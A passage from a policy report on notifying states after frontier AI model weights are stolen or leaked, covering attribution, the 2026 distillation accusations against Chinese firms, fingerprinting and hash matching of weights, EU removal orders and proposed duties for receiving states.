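The developer holds most of the evidence for the first two claims, so investigators may be able to confirm them within days if the logs survive. Attribution, the third claim, depends on evidence from outside the developer's systems. A network address identifies only the last machine in a chain, and that machine often belongs to someone uninvolved. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) describes a warning from CISA and partner agencies in several countries that Chinese state-backed groups hide behind hijacked home and office devices. One network used this way, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices. If one of the six addresses belonged to a router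 in a Lisbon flat, Canada would need help from the Portuguese police, who might find only that the traffic had come through another router.

Intruders also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code made to resemble the work of North Korean hackers, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Investigators who identify the hackers may still not know who the hackers work for.

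In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that hackers had entered many organisations, including US government agencies, through an update to SolarWinds software. US agencies said in January that the hackers were likely Russian, and the White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April, four months after the disclosure. Attribution was faster in March 2021, when Microsoft named a Chinese state-backed group on the same day it disclosed attacks on its Exchange email servers, although the US government and its allies did not blame China until July.

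A four-month wait would be a serious problem after a theft of weights, because open-weight models might have closed most of the gap with the stolen model by then.

### How existing systems handle cause and blame

Article 7 of the International Health Regulations requires a state with evidence of an unusual health event on its territory to give WHO all relevant public health information, "irrespective of origin or source". A government that suspects a deliberate release therefore cannot wait for the police to identify the culprit before reporting it. States report the cause of an accident under the Early Notification Convention, and companies report whether they suspect a malicious act under NIS2, but neither requires them to name a culprit. Gomez and colleagues also left intent out of their criteria for escalating AI incidents.

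The UN's 2015 expert group on cyber norms said that states should consider all relevant information about an incident, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution. It warned that an attack launched from a country's territory or networks may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations "should be substantiated". The 2021 group added that an assessment can draw on the incident's technical features, its scale and consultations between the states concerned. A government could hardly do all this within the 24 hours proposed for a first notice. The norms do not specify how much evidence an accuser should publish.

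The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) used separate teams to investigate whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria and who had used them. Its Fact-Finding Mission, created in 2014 after reports of chlorine attacks, had a mandate to investigate only the first question. A joint investigation with the United Nations, set up in 2015, investigated the second until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify perpetrators in Syria, and it set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do so.

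Investigators can confirm an attack years before they identify the attacker. In March 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. The identification team blamed the Syrian air force almost four years later, in January 2023. If one team had been responsible for both findings, governments might have waited until 2023 for an official answer on whether the attack was chemical. Syria and Russia rejected both reports, however, even though the first did not say who was responsible.

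### The distillation accusations of 2026

The closest recent precedent for an official warning that names the suspects is the US campaign against Chinese companies over distillation. AI developers made the first accusations. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

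In a 23 April memorandum to government departments, NSTM-4, the White House science office accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The memo did not name any companies (Defense One, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists the memo's four commitments: to share information with US companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

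The names appeared the next day in a State Department cable to US diplomatic posts around the world. *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, a Reuters report carried by GMA News, says the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax and instructed diplomats to raise the subject with foreign officials. The cable's stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to prepare for possible follow-up. The State Department sent Beijing a separate message.

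Some accounts wrongly describe these events as theft of the models themselves. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) says that foreign entities were breaking into American networks to extract frontier models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a think tank brief, repeats an allegation that DeepSeek stole "components of ChatGPT", although it also says distillation need not involve hacking. The US government's memo refers instead to proxy accounts and to jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory, describes companies sending queries and training on the answers. This may break a developer's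 terms of use, but it is not a weight breach.

China rejected the accusations from the start, calling them groundless and an attack on the progress of its AI industry, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026* (2026). In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its new model, Kimi K3. The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports that Moonshot attributed the model's performance to its own architectural changes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

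China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest Chinese reply in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It said that the United States had neither evidence nor a legal basis, that many American companies also distilled Chinese models, and that China would take any measures necessary to defend its interests. The legal point has some force, since distillation is not illegal in itself, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Khaleej Times. But accusing the United States of a double standard does not answer the allegation that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts.

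The September advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That wording does not go as far as blaming the state. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is generally responsible for private conduct if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, but awareness alone is not enough. Whoever writes a weight-breach notice would need to be equally careful about whether they are accusing a company, a hacking group or a government.

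The agencies' advisory listed which American models each company had allegedly used and for what, so the Chinese state newspaper Global Times went too far when it complained that the advisory offered no evidence (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). But outsiders cannot check the list, and part of it looks wrong. The agencies claim that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but a mistake like this gives the accused an easy way to dismiss the rest.

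### What naming achieves, and what it risks

Knowing who the attacker is can help defenders. In August 2025, the NSA and other US and foreign agencies exposed Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had targeted telecommunications, transport and government networks (NSA, 2025). The agencies named companies linked to the attacks and published defensive guidance. If the same hackers stole a model, a security team that knew this could use years of earlier research on their methods. But defenders can get much of this benefit from technical traces alone, and the draft notice already has a field for those.

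A name also helps countries that host the suspect's equipment. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, probably to train its models. If a thief were running a stolen model there, Thai officials would need to know which customer to investigate. But Canada could tell Thailand privately, without naming the suspect to every other state.

Another argument for naming the suspected thief is deterrence. Just Security supports a bill that would create a public list of companies that extract American models and let the president impose sanctions on them. It argues that the government would have more leverage if it could withhold sanctions from companies that stopped. Lawfare, an American national security publication, doubted that the White House plan would frighten China's AI laboratories. The evidence so far supports that doubt. Anthropic named Moonshot in February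 and the State Department named it in April, yet the US government says that Moonshot went on to distill Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced in June. Naming therefore did not deter the company, unless the accusation is false, which would be a serious public error by the government. The case does not show whether sanctions would have worked, but they could begin later than the warning.

If investigators name a suspect whenever they are 90% sure, and their confidence is justified, they have about a 65% chance of accusing at least one innocent party over ten unrelated thefts. The sender can write "probably" in the notice, but the accused government and the press may ignore that word. A later correction would not undo damage already done by sanctions or retaliation.

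Fears of escalation may be exaggerated, at least for accusations against companies. Xi still visited Washington about two weeks after the September advisory, and the two governments announced their channel for AI incidents. An accusation that an intelligence service had stolen a frontier model would be harder for them to set aside. Private discussion may also achieve more than a public accusation. According to a US official quoted by Khaleej Times, Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July defended distillation but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. This is only the American account, and the officials made no firm commitment, but they offered more than Beijing had in public.

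Naming a suspect can also expose a government's sources. Kratsios said that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models. A detail like that could prompt a company to search for an informant, even if the detail came from elsewhere. A government can protect its source by publishing only its conclusion, but then it cannot easily meet the UN standard of substantiating its accusation. Because the best evidence of who committed a covert theft is often secret, this conflict is hard to avoid.

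Finally, naming a suspect takes time, because a government will usually consult its lawyers, ministers and allies before accusing another state. This could take weeks even when the investigators agree. Making the name optional would only partly solve the problem. Once some notices named a suspect, other governments would ask why the next one did not, and the sender would face pressure to guess or to delay. A rule that kept suspects' names out of every first notice would avoid that pressure, because other governments could not infer anything from a missing name.

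### When the suspect is entitled to the notice

Suppose again that Canada suspects country X, which belongs to the same 120-member body and has a right to receive its notices. Canada has three main options.

| Option | If X is the thief | If X is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Name X in a notice to every member | X learns at once that Canada suspects it, and can destroy evidence | Canada has wrongly accused X in front of everyone, and X may refuse to help |
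| Send the same notice to every member except X | X probably learns the same things through a leak | Canada has wrongly accused X and denied it a warning |
| Send everyone a neutral notice, and deal with attribution later | X learns that Canada has found the theft, but not whom it suspects | X can protect its hospitals and help trace the thief |

The news would probably leak even if Canada left X out to avoid warning the suspected thief. Reuters obtained the State Department's April cable, even though Washington had sent it only to its own diplomats. Leaving X out would also break the rule that every member receives the notice, and another government could later use the same excuse to exclude a rival it merely disliked.

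The neutral notice is the best of the three. It would contain only what the draft form sends to all states. X would not receive the technical traces, which go only to trusted states, but neither would about a hundred others, so its exclusion would not amount to an accusation. Canada could name its suspect orally to one or two trusted states that needed to know, for instance because the same hackers were already inside their networks.

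Canada could then raise its suspicion with X privately, publish a joint statement with its allies or do nothing further. The State Department's separate message to Beijing is a partial precedent, although Washington was already naming the companies to other governments. Canada should be free to choose, since a duty to accuse would push governments to reach conclusions too early. However, if the thief has already gone public, for example a gang that advertises the model for sale, Canada could report the thief's claim in the first notice, marked as unverified.

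Under this approach, other states may keep cooperating with the thief if Canada takes four months to conclude that X was responsible, or drops the matter to protect a trade deal. An independent team like the OPCW's could reduce that risk, but it would need the developer's logs and perhaps secret intelligence, and X would have a say in its budget and mandate. A more realistic start would be a list of outside experts whom the notifying state could invite to review its evidence. Their support would make a later accusation more credible, although a government that relied mainly on an informant might still be unable to show them the most important evidence.

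## Containing leaked weights after a notice

A state that receives a notice has to decide how to respond, whether or not the notice names a suspect. For stolen nuclear material, the CPPNM's original Article 5, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CPPNM and Amendment*, requires parties to help recover and protect the material "to the maximum feasible extent" when another state asks. Each party acts within its own law, so a foreign request does not let police search a warehouse without a warrant.

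### Why nobody can recover a file

Under the CPPNM, the states concerned are also expected to coordinate through diplomatic or other agreed channels and to return any material they find. The 2005 amendment was meant partly to strengthen this cooperation. According to the foreword of the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006), it expanded cooperation on rapid measures to locate and recover stolen or smuggled material.

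Seizing a drive of stolen weights doesn't show that the thief has no other copies, whereas police who recover two kilograms of stolen uranium can weigh it to confirm that the thief has none of it left. Returning the drive also does little for a developer that still has its own copy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that weights deliberately released to the public have "no undo button", and this applies equally to leaks.

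Therefore, no state could fulfil a duty to recover weights. States could instead try to contain a breach by reducing the number of copies, slowing their spread and making them harder to use.

### What happened to the LLaMA and Miqu copies

Meta tried to have copies of LLaMA removed. Hugging Face's public log, *takedown notices*, lists a request from Meta dated 6 March 2023, three days after the torrent appeared. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records one case in which the platform posted Meta's request on the model's page and asked both sides to respond in public. The uploader denied any intention to infringe copyright and pointed readers to two other copies.

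On 20 March a company acting for Meta sent GitHub, a software-sharing site, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). The notice targeted llama-dl, Shawn Presser's tool for downloading the models. The company had also reviewed what it called a representative number of forks, which are other users' copies of the tool, and believed that all or most of them infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories (project folders) in the network.

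Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports that GitHub restored the material after the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect it. Meta does not appear to have taken further legal action. Even a permanent removal would have affected only one convenient way of getting the weights. CyberScoop reported soon after the leak that people could easily download LLaMA through several torrents, and that someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

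LLaMA is still easy to find. The Hugging Face page *llama-7b*, by huggyllama, offers the smallest version to people who already have Meta's permission but have lost their files. In February 2025 it showed 193,615 downloads in the previous month. The number of people may be much lower, because automated software may account for many of the downloads. Meta had released later models under looser terms by then, so it may have stopped caring about the old one.

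Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face remove Miqu. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch commented on the upload, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". The comment became a popular joke. Users in the discussion that followed, *Might consider attribution*, thanked Mistral for its attitude and also asked for the full-precision weights. On 7 February the user BarraHome reported another copy as stolen in *Ethical issue(s)*, then closed the report the same day.

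The original Miqu files were still online in April 2025, when Hugging Face showed 712 downloads. In August 2026 the platform also hosted modified versions, which had few users. wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* had 28 downloads in a month, and *miquliz 120b GGUF*, which mixes Miqu with another model, had five.

LLaMA remained popular despite Meta's removal campaign. Its smallest model runs on a home computer and became a standard starting point for research. Miqu faded without a removal campaign, but newer open-weight models soon overtook it, so the comparison does not show that removal requests backfire. Neither case shows what a fast, coordinated effort would achieve, because Meta acted alone and Mistral did not try to have copies removed.

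### How a platform could recognise a copy

The simplest method is an exact hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing one digit of a file almost certainly changes its hash. A developer can send a platform the hash without sending the model, and the platform can check millions of files against it with little effort. With a modern hash function, a false match is so unlikely that the platform can ignore the possibility.

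Exact hash matching fails once someone alters the file. *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF* offers LLaMA's largest model at several levels of compression, each with its own hash. Miqu's uploader posted three compressed versions, and others then converted the model back to a larger format and merged it with itself or with other models. A platform searching only for the hash of Mistral's own file would have missed them all. Exact hashes are most useful in the first hours, before many people have modified the model. They also work for torrents, whose users all share identical pieces, but no single company can remove a file shared that way.

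A model fingerprint based on the weights can survive such changes. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have little resemblance in the fine pattern of their weights. Further training alters the numbers but leaves much of the pattern intact. Three papers from 2025 suggest how reliable such methods are:

| Paper | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
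| Zhu and colleagues, *Independence Tests for Language Models* | 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models | Identified every related pair |
| Zeng and colleagues, *AWM* | 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, after changes such as further training and pruning (cutting out parts of a model) | No missed or false matches |
| Nasery and colleagues, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* | Deliberate attacks on ten fingerprinting schemes | The attacks defeated all ten and left the models useful |

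The first two results are impressive, but the samples are small. With no false matches among 90 unrelated pairs, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. At that rate, a search of all of them would wrongly flag about 6,000. A platform should therefore have an expert check each match before removing anything.

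A correct match can also mislead, because it shows only that two models have a common ancestor, not that anyone stole one of them. Mistral built Miqu from Llama 2, so a test for resemblance to Miqu might also flag thousands of lawful models that other people built from Llama 2.

The third paper concerns schemes for recognising a model by its behaviour. For example, a developer might train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then put the question to a suspicious online service. This would be valuable after a covert theft because it doesn't require access to the weights. But whoever runs the stolen model can filter its answers or retrain it, and the attacks in the paper succeeded, so such a test is better at catching careless users than a capable intelligence service.

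A watermark is a mark that the developer deliberately adds, and it can be different in each customer's copy. The watermark in the leaked Miqu file may have helped Mistral trace the file to a customer within three days, but the company has not explained how it traced the file. A user asked in the comments whether compression had removed the watermark, but nobody gave a reliable answer.

The exact hash is the easiest identifier to share in a notice because it reveals nothing about how the model works. A thief who saw it could alter the stolen file to avoid a match, so the notifying state should send it to platforms and cloud companies rather than to every government. The developer can keep the fingerprint private and test suspicious public files itself, so that outsiders receive no data about the weights.

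### One-hour removal orders in the EU

A 2021 EU regulation lets national authorities order online services to remove terrorist content. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights says a service must remove the material, or block access to it in all member states, within one hour of receiving the order. Before sending a service its first order, an authority must normally explain the procedure at least 12 hours in advance, which delays that order.

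Authorities in the EU issued more than 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism*. They also made almost 190,000 referrals, which are requests for a service to remove content voluntarily. As of April 2025, 92% of orders had led to removal.

The orders work across borders within the EU. heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* reports that the German police issued 245 orders in 2025, 203 of them to services outside Germany, and that the services failed to carry out only 0.8%. Police elsewhere have less experience with them. Irish police issued their first order only in 2025, according to Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

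A removal rate of 92% is less reassuring for weights than for propaganda, because one surviving copy of the weights can replace all the others. The same rate works well against propaganda, since each removal reduces the audience. If ten services each hold a copy of the weights and each independently has a 92% chance of removing it, the chance that all ten copies disappear is 43%. With fifty copies, the chance falls to under 2%.

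Geographic limits are another weakness. X's *TERREG Report 2025* says the company withholds ordered content only within the EU. A person in Paris could still download a leaked model by connecting through a server outside the EU. HeadTopics' *BKA nutzt Löschersuchen als bevorzugtes Mittel gegen Terrorinhalte online*, a summary of a German news report, mentions unresolved questions about hosting companies with no representative in the EU.

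States could not apply this law to weights as it stands. Its definition covers instructions for making weapons, for example, but only when they serve a terrorist purpose. A model that could produce such instructions is not itself a set of instructions, and the person who leaked it may have no interest in terrorism. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2024) also describes the law as dealing with dissemination to the public, so the law would not cover a thief's private copy on a rented server.

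A version for weights would need a law in each participating country that did four things:

- made it unlawful to host the weights of a covered model without permission
- named an authority that could order their removal
- let that authority act on a foreign government's notice, supported by a hash or an expert comparison
- gave the host and the uploader a right of appeal.

Copyright law would be available sooner, but it is a weak substitute. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. Miqu enthusiasts such as wolfram say it does not, and Meta did not go to court to test this. Hugging Face may also restore material after a counter-notice unless the claimant starts legal action within 14 US business days, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*.

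### Hash-sharing between companies

Companies can also act together without an order. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. When one member adds a hash, the others can search their own services for the same material and decide whether to remove it. They rely mainly on their terms of service, so no government has to prove that the material is illegal.

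The system considerably slowed the spread of the attacker's video after the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, but did not stop it. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, which means about 300,000 got through. Users kept altering the video, and Facebook added hashes for more than 800 visibly different versions to the shared database.

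Model-hosting platforms and cloud companies could use contracts to set up a similar database for leaked weights, without a new treaty. They would need to agree on who could add a hash, because a developer might otherwise try to get a competitor's lawful model removed. They could, for example, require confirmation from the developer's government. Platforms could check public uploads fairly easily under their terms of service, but searching customers' private storage would be far more intrusive and in many countries would need a specific legal basis, such as a warrant.

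### Five duties for a receiving state

The following duties and time limits are an original proposal. They are listed in the order in which a state should start them, although several would soon run at the same time.

| Duty | Time limit | After a leak | After a covert theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence | 24 hours after a request | Useful for finding the uploader | Useful if the thief used a server in the country |
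| 2. Ask hosts to remove copies | One hour after confirming a match | Partly effective | Nothing to remove |
| 3. Alert cloud providers | 24 hours | Can stop some people from running the model | Can reveal a careless thief |
| 4. Protect likely targets | Begin within 24 hours | Useful | Useful |
| 5. Report back | Seven days, then monthly | Useful for counting copies | Useful if anyone finds a trace |

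Preserving evidence comes first because companies overwrite their logs and a host that deletes an upload may also delete the records of who posted it. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime lets one party ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal legal request. Canada and Brazil are both parties, so in the invented Larkfield case, Canada could ask Brazil to preserve the records of a Brazilian server. China and Russia are not parties and would need a separate arrangement.

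Governments should send removal requests to all the main hosts at once and announce them only afterwards. When Civitai, a site for image models, announced a ban on models imitating real people, it gave users some time before removing the models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised an archive and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

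Most people would have to rent chips from a cloud provider to run a frontier model, so providers could help contain leaked or stolen weights. After a leak, a provider could refuse to run the model for customers who had no permission. After a covert theft, it could check whether any customer had used the intruder's IP addresses or payment details. It could not find the weights if the thief had encrypted them, and it would see nothing if the thief ran the model in the thief's own data centre, as a large state probably would.

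Protecting likely targets is the only duty that works almost equally well after a leak and after a covert theft, since a hospital can install overdue updates without anyone knowing where the model is. It deserves most of the effort after a covert theft. It works even when the thief is another government in the same notification system and reports, truthfully or not, that it found nothing.

The final report can be short, but it should list which hosts acted, how many copies they removed and whether anyone had used the model. States should report even when they have found nothing, since otherwise the notifying state cannot tell whether a country searched or ignored the notice. Most of these duties require effort rather than results, so a small state that asked its two hosting companies for help would have complied even if one of them refused.

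### Is removal worth the trouble?

Critics can point out that copies of popular models have always stayed online. In April 2024, Microsoft withdrew its open-weight model WizardLM 2 within hours of its release because the company had missed a required test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already copied the model and uploaded it elsewhere. A foreign ministry is unlikely to contain a leak if Microsoft could not withdraw its own release the same day.

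However, frontier models are much larger than these older ones, so they take longer to copy. Downloading the two-terabyte model in the earlier illustration would take about 44 hours on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. If a host removed the file an hour after the upload, only people with connections faster than about 4.4 gigabits per second could have finished. Size helps less in practice, because someone has to notice the upload first, a compressed version might be a quarter of the size, and torrent users can combine their partial copies. Still, a delay of two or three days would give hospitals and banks time to install updates before thousands of people had the model.

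Removal can also make a leaked model harder to use. People looking for it would have to trust files from strangers, which might contain malicious software, and find a provider willing to run them. This would not stop an intelligence service or a well-organised gang, but it might discourage an amateur. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for leaked weights, so it supports making inexpensive removal requests but not building a costly system of internet surveillance.

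Removal requests can draw attention to a leak, as Hugging Face's public discussion of Meta's request did. That matters little if the leak has already been widely reported. If only a few people have noticed an upload, the state should contact the host confidentially and postpone any public statement until the host has acted. It should eventually disclose the request, because otherwise the uploader could not appeal and outsiders could not check whether the government had used its powers properly.

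The burden on lawful research is a more serious objection. By February 2025, people had built 590 small add-ons for huggyllama's copy of the smallest LLaMA model. GitHub removed 403 repositories after Meta's agent had looked at only some of them. Official orders can be wrong too. heise online reports that the German police received objections to six of their orders in 2025, and all six succeeded. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that efforts to remove terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers.

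These mistakes are a reason to keep the power narrow. It should cover only models on the always-notify list, and not papers about the model, software that can run any model, or unrelated models that happen to produce a match. Researchers who need to study a leaked model, for instance to learn how to defend against it, could apply for permission to keep a secured copy. Each order should expire after six months unless the authority shows that no open-weight model is as capable as the leaked one.
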